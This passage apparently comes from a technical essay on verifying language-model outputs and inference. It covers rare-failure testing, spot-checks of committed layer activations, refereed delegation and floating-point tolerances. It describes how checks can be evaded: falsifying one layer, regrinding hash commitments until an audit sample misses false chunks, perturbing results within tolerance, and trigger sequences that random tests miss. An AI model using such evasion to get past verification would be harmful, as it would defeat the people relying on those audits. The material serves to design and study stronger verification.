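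A kernel can check two theorems about such a test. The first is that for any model that fails on at least a fraction p of inputs, at most a fraction δ of all possible samples of size n contain no failure. The second is that the model being tested doesn't fail on any of the n inputs in a given list. As with Freivalds' test, a person still has to trust that the list is a random sample.

The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about, and the model's developer must not choose them. A model that fails on one in a thousand inputs still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so a developer who draws 20 sets of 3,000 and publishes the best one will probably have a set without failures. The weights must also be final before the draw, or the developer could train the model on the test inputs.

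Failure needs a definition that a program can evaluate. For harmful answers, testers often use another language model as a judge. The kernel would then have to run the judge too, and the theorem would be about the judge's verdict.

Even a perfect random sample is weak evidence about attacks, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. Suppose one sequence of five tokens always triggers a failure. With a vocabulary of 100,300 tokens, the probability that it appears at a given position in uniformly random text is about 10⁻²⁵. No random sample of feasible size would include it, but an attacker who knows the sequence can cause the failure every time.

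The distribution of inputs can also shift without an attacker. If no input becomes more than k times as likely, the failure rate grows at most k-fold, but k can be very large even when people only change their phrasing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

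A language model usually picks its tokens at random, so one answer is not enough to judge how it responds to a prompt. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. When a kernel runs the model, the random seed is part of the input, so each theorem covers only one seed.

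### Estimating very rare failures

Direct testing can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, because the tester will almost always see no failures in either case. Newer methods sample more heavily from inputs likely to cause failures, then correct the estimate for that bias.

Angell and colleagues sample answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If the copy gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting makes the estimate right on average. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

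This estimate lacks the zero-failure rule's guarantee. A harmful answer that the copy gives less often than the original counts as more than one failure, and a few such answers can dominate the result. As one remedy, Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the copy at every token. With equal parts of both, an answer of T tokens counts as at most 2ᵀ failures, but for long answers that limit is much too high to give a useful confidence bound.

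Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel and periodically copy those that seem likely to fail, dropping some of the others. The copies share the weight of the answers they replace, which keeps the estimate right on average. In a test on a 33-million-parameter story model, the true failure probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best version needed half as many samples as direct testing, while a version guided only by the failure score needed more than twice as many as direct testing. Even with the best version, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate.

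*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ in transformers with one to four layers. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten have a joint probability of 10⁻⁹. Searching through texts often finds no failures, so the method searches through the model's internal activations, drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. A poor fit makes the estimate wrong. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics.

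A kernel could recompute the arithmetic behind any of these estimates, but of the methods here, only direct testing gives a useful confidence bound that holds for any model.

### Re-checking some of the layers

The second use of sampling starts from a recorded run, which contains the vector after every layer. A checker picks m of the L layers at random, recomputes them and compares the results with the record. If exactly one layer is wrong, the checker finds it with probability m/L. If b layers are wrong, the probability of finding at least one is

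1 − C(L − b, m) / C(L, m)

where C(L, m) is the number of ways to choose m layers out of L. For 100 layers, this gives:

| Layers checked | 1 wrong | 10 wrong | 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 30% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 95 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

To find a single wrong layer with 95% probability, the checker has to do 95% of the work. One wrong layer is enough to change the answer. A provider can replace the vector after layer 50 with one that leads to a different answer, then compute layers 51 to 100 correctly from there, so that only one of the record's 100 steps is false. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that an ordinary record has no error-correcting code to spread such a change over much of the data.

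One system divides a run into chunks and produces cryptographic proofs for a random few. For Llama-2-70B, it always proves the first and last of 163 chunks, plus three of the 161 in the middle, so its chance of catching a single wrong middle chunk is 3/161, or 1.9%. Proving took 21 minutes and checking took 46 seconds. On the smaller TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47 and would have an 11% chance of catching a single wrong middle chunk.

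Repeated audits help if the provider keeps cheating. If each audit has a 3/161 chance of catching the cheat, 160 independent audits will catch it with 95% probability. Alternatively, a large penalty can deter a provider who is rarely caught. Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty must be at least 54 times what the provider gains by cheating, even if someone audits every run.

An auditor can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a check recognises only 1% of the false answers, each audit has a 0.001 probability of catching the provider, and the zero-failure rule again gives about 3,000 audits. That many audits can expose a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model, as long as they look like ordinary requests, but they would almost certainly miss a single falsified answer among millions.

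*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes checking the layers where attacks are likely, which covered up to 75% more of the attacked layers for the same effort. But an attacker who knows the selection rule could target the other layers.

### Committing before the draw

All these probabilities hold only if the provider fixes the record before learning which layers the checker will pick. Otherwise, the provider could compute only those layers honestly. The provider therefore first commits to all activations, for example with a Merkle tree, and the checker then picks the layers. *VeriLLM* (2025) computes the random positions only after every commitment is public.

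Deriving the sample from a hash of the commitment is unsafe, because a dishonest provider can change a vector, commit again and repeat until the sample misses the false chunks. Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2, with two false chunks among 25 and a sample of three. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and the attack succeeded after 1.35 attempts on average. The random number has to come from outside, such as from a public source at a time agreed in advance.

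A kernel can prove that the sampled layers are correct for the committed vectors and that the sample follows from the random number by the agreed rule. The method still relies on the unproven assumptions that nobody could predict the number and that the provider committed only once, before the number appeared.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A second party with fast hardware can find a single wrong step without any luck. The protocol, called refereed delegation, works like this:

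1. Two providers run the same computation and commit to all intermediate results.
2. If their outputs differ, a referee compares their hashes at the midpoint. If these agree, the first difference lies in the second half, otherwise in the first.
3. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one operation is left. Both providers accept its inputs but claim different outputs.
4. The referee recomputes this operation.

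The one-billion-parameter model's weight matrices produce 425,000 outputs per token, so finding the first disputed output takes about 19 rounds. Each output is a sum of at most 6,656 products. Lean's kernel could check the disputed sum in 0.5 to 2.3 seconds, even with emulated floats, compared with up to 3.6 days for the whole pass. Hashing that sum's weights and inputs with BLAKE3 to confirm that they match the commitments would take another two to three seconds.

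*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) uses this method for ordinary programs and narrows the dispute to one processor instruction. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to neural networks and stops at one operation, such as a matrix product, so the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources used to run the model. At least two providers have to run the model, and the correct output wins if at least one of them is honest.

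*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids running everything twice by treating a result as final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. On models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds of halving, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a forward pass. Without a dispute, the system slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

In a dispute, the kernel proves that one operation on the agreed inputs does not give the claimed output. This refutes the run without relying on probability. If no one disputes a run, the kernel proves no theorem about it, and trusting the run means assuming that an honest party recomputed it and would have objected in time to any error.

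### Differences between machines

Honest providers can also disagree, because different machines add floating-point numbers in different orders. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which running the same prompt 1,000 times without random token choice produced 80 different outputs.

One solution is to fix the order of all operations. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that gives identical results on different GPUs. It slows large matrix products by less than 30% and a small Llama model by about 60%. *EigenAI* (2026) also requires bit-identical results, so that a simple comparison settles a dispute. A kernel can then check an exact equation, provided it emulates the same rounding in the same order.

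The other solution is to accept small differences. Yao and colleagues tested how far an attacker can exploit this by changing intermediate results within the permitted tolerance until the model's prediction changes:

| Tolerance for each operation | Successful attacks, BERT-large | Successful attacks, Qwen3-8B | Can a kernel prove that honest runs stay within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for every rounding | 15–59% | 6–13% | Yes |
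| Statistical bound on the rounding | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | Only by assuming that rounding errors behave randomly |
| Differences measured on four types of GPU | 0% | 0% | No |

For transformers, the measured differences are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. But they come from a sample of inputs and machines, and using them in a dispute requires a committee with an honest majority. A kernel can fully justify only the theoretical bounds, which are easier to exploit because they are looser. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer a network's final result, so checking that every layer is within a tolerance does not guarantee that the output is correct.

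*DiFR* instead compares the tokens. If the provider and checker use the same random seed, over 98% of tokens match. If the provider secretly stores the weights in 4 bits, the test can detect this from the mismatches almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or within two tokens if the provider also supplies short fingerprints of the activations. Like the audits of whole requests, this test detects a persistent change of model much better than a single altered token, a limitation that integer models avoid.
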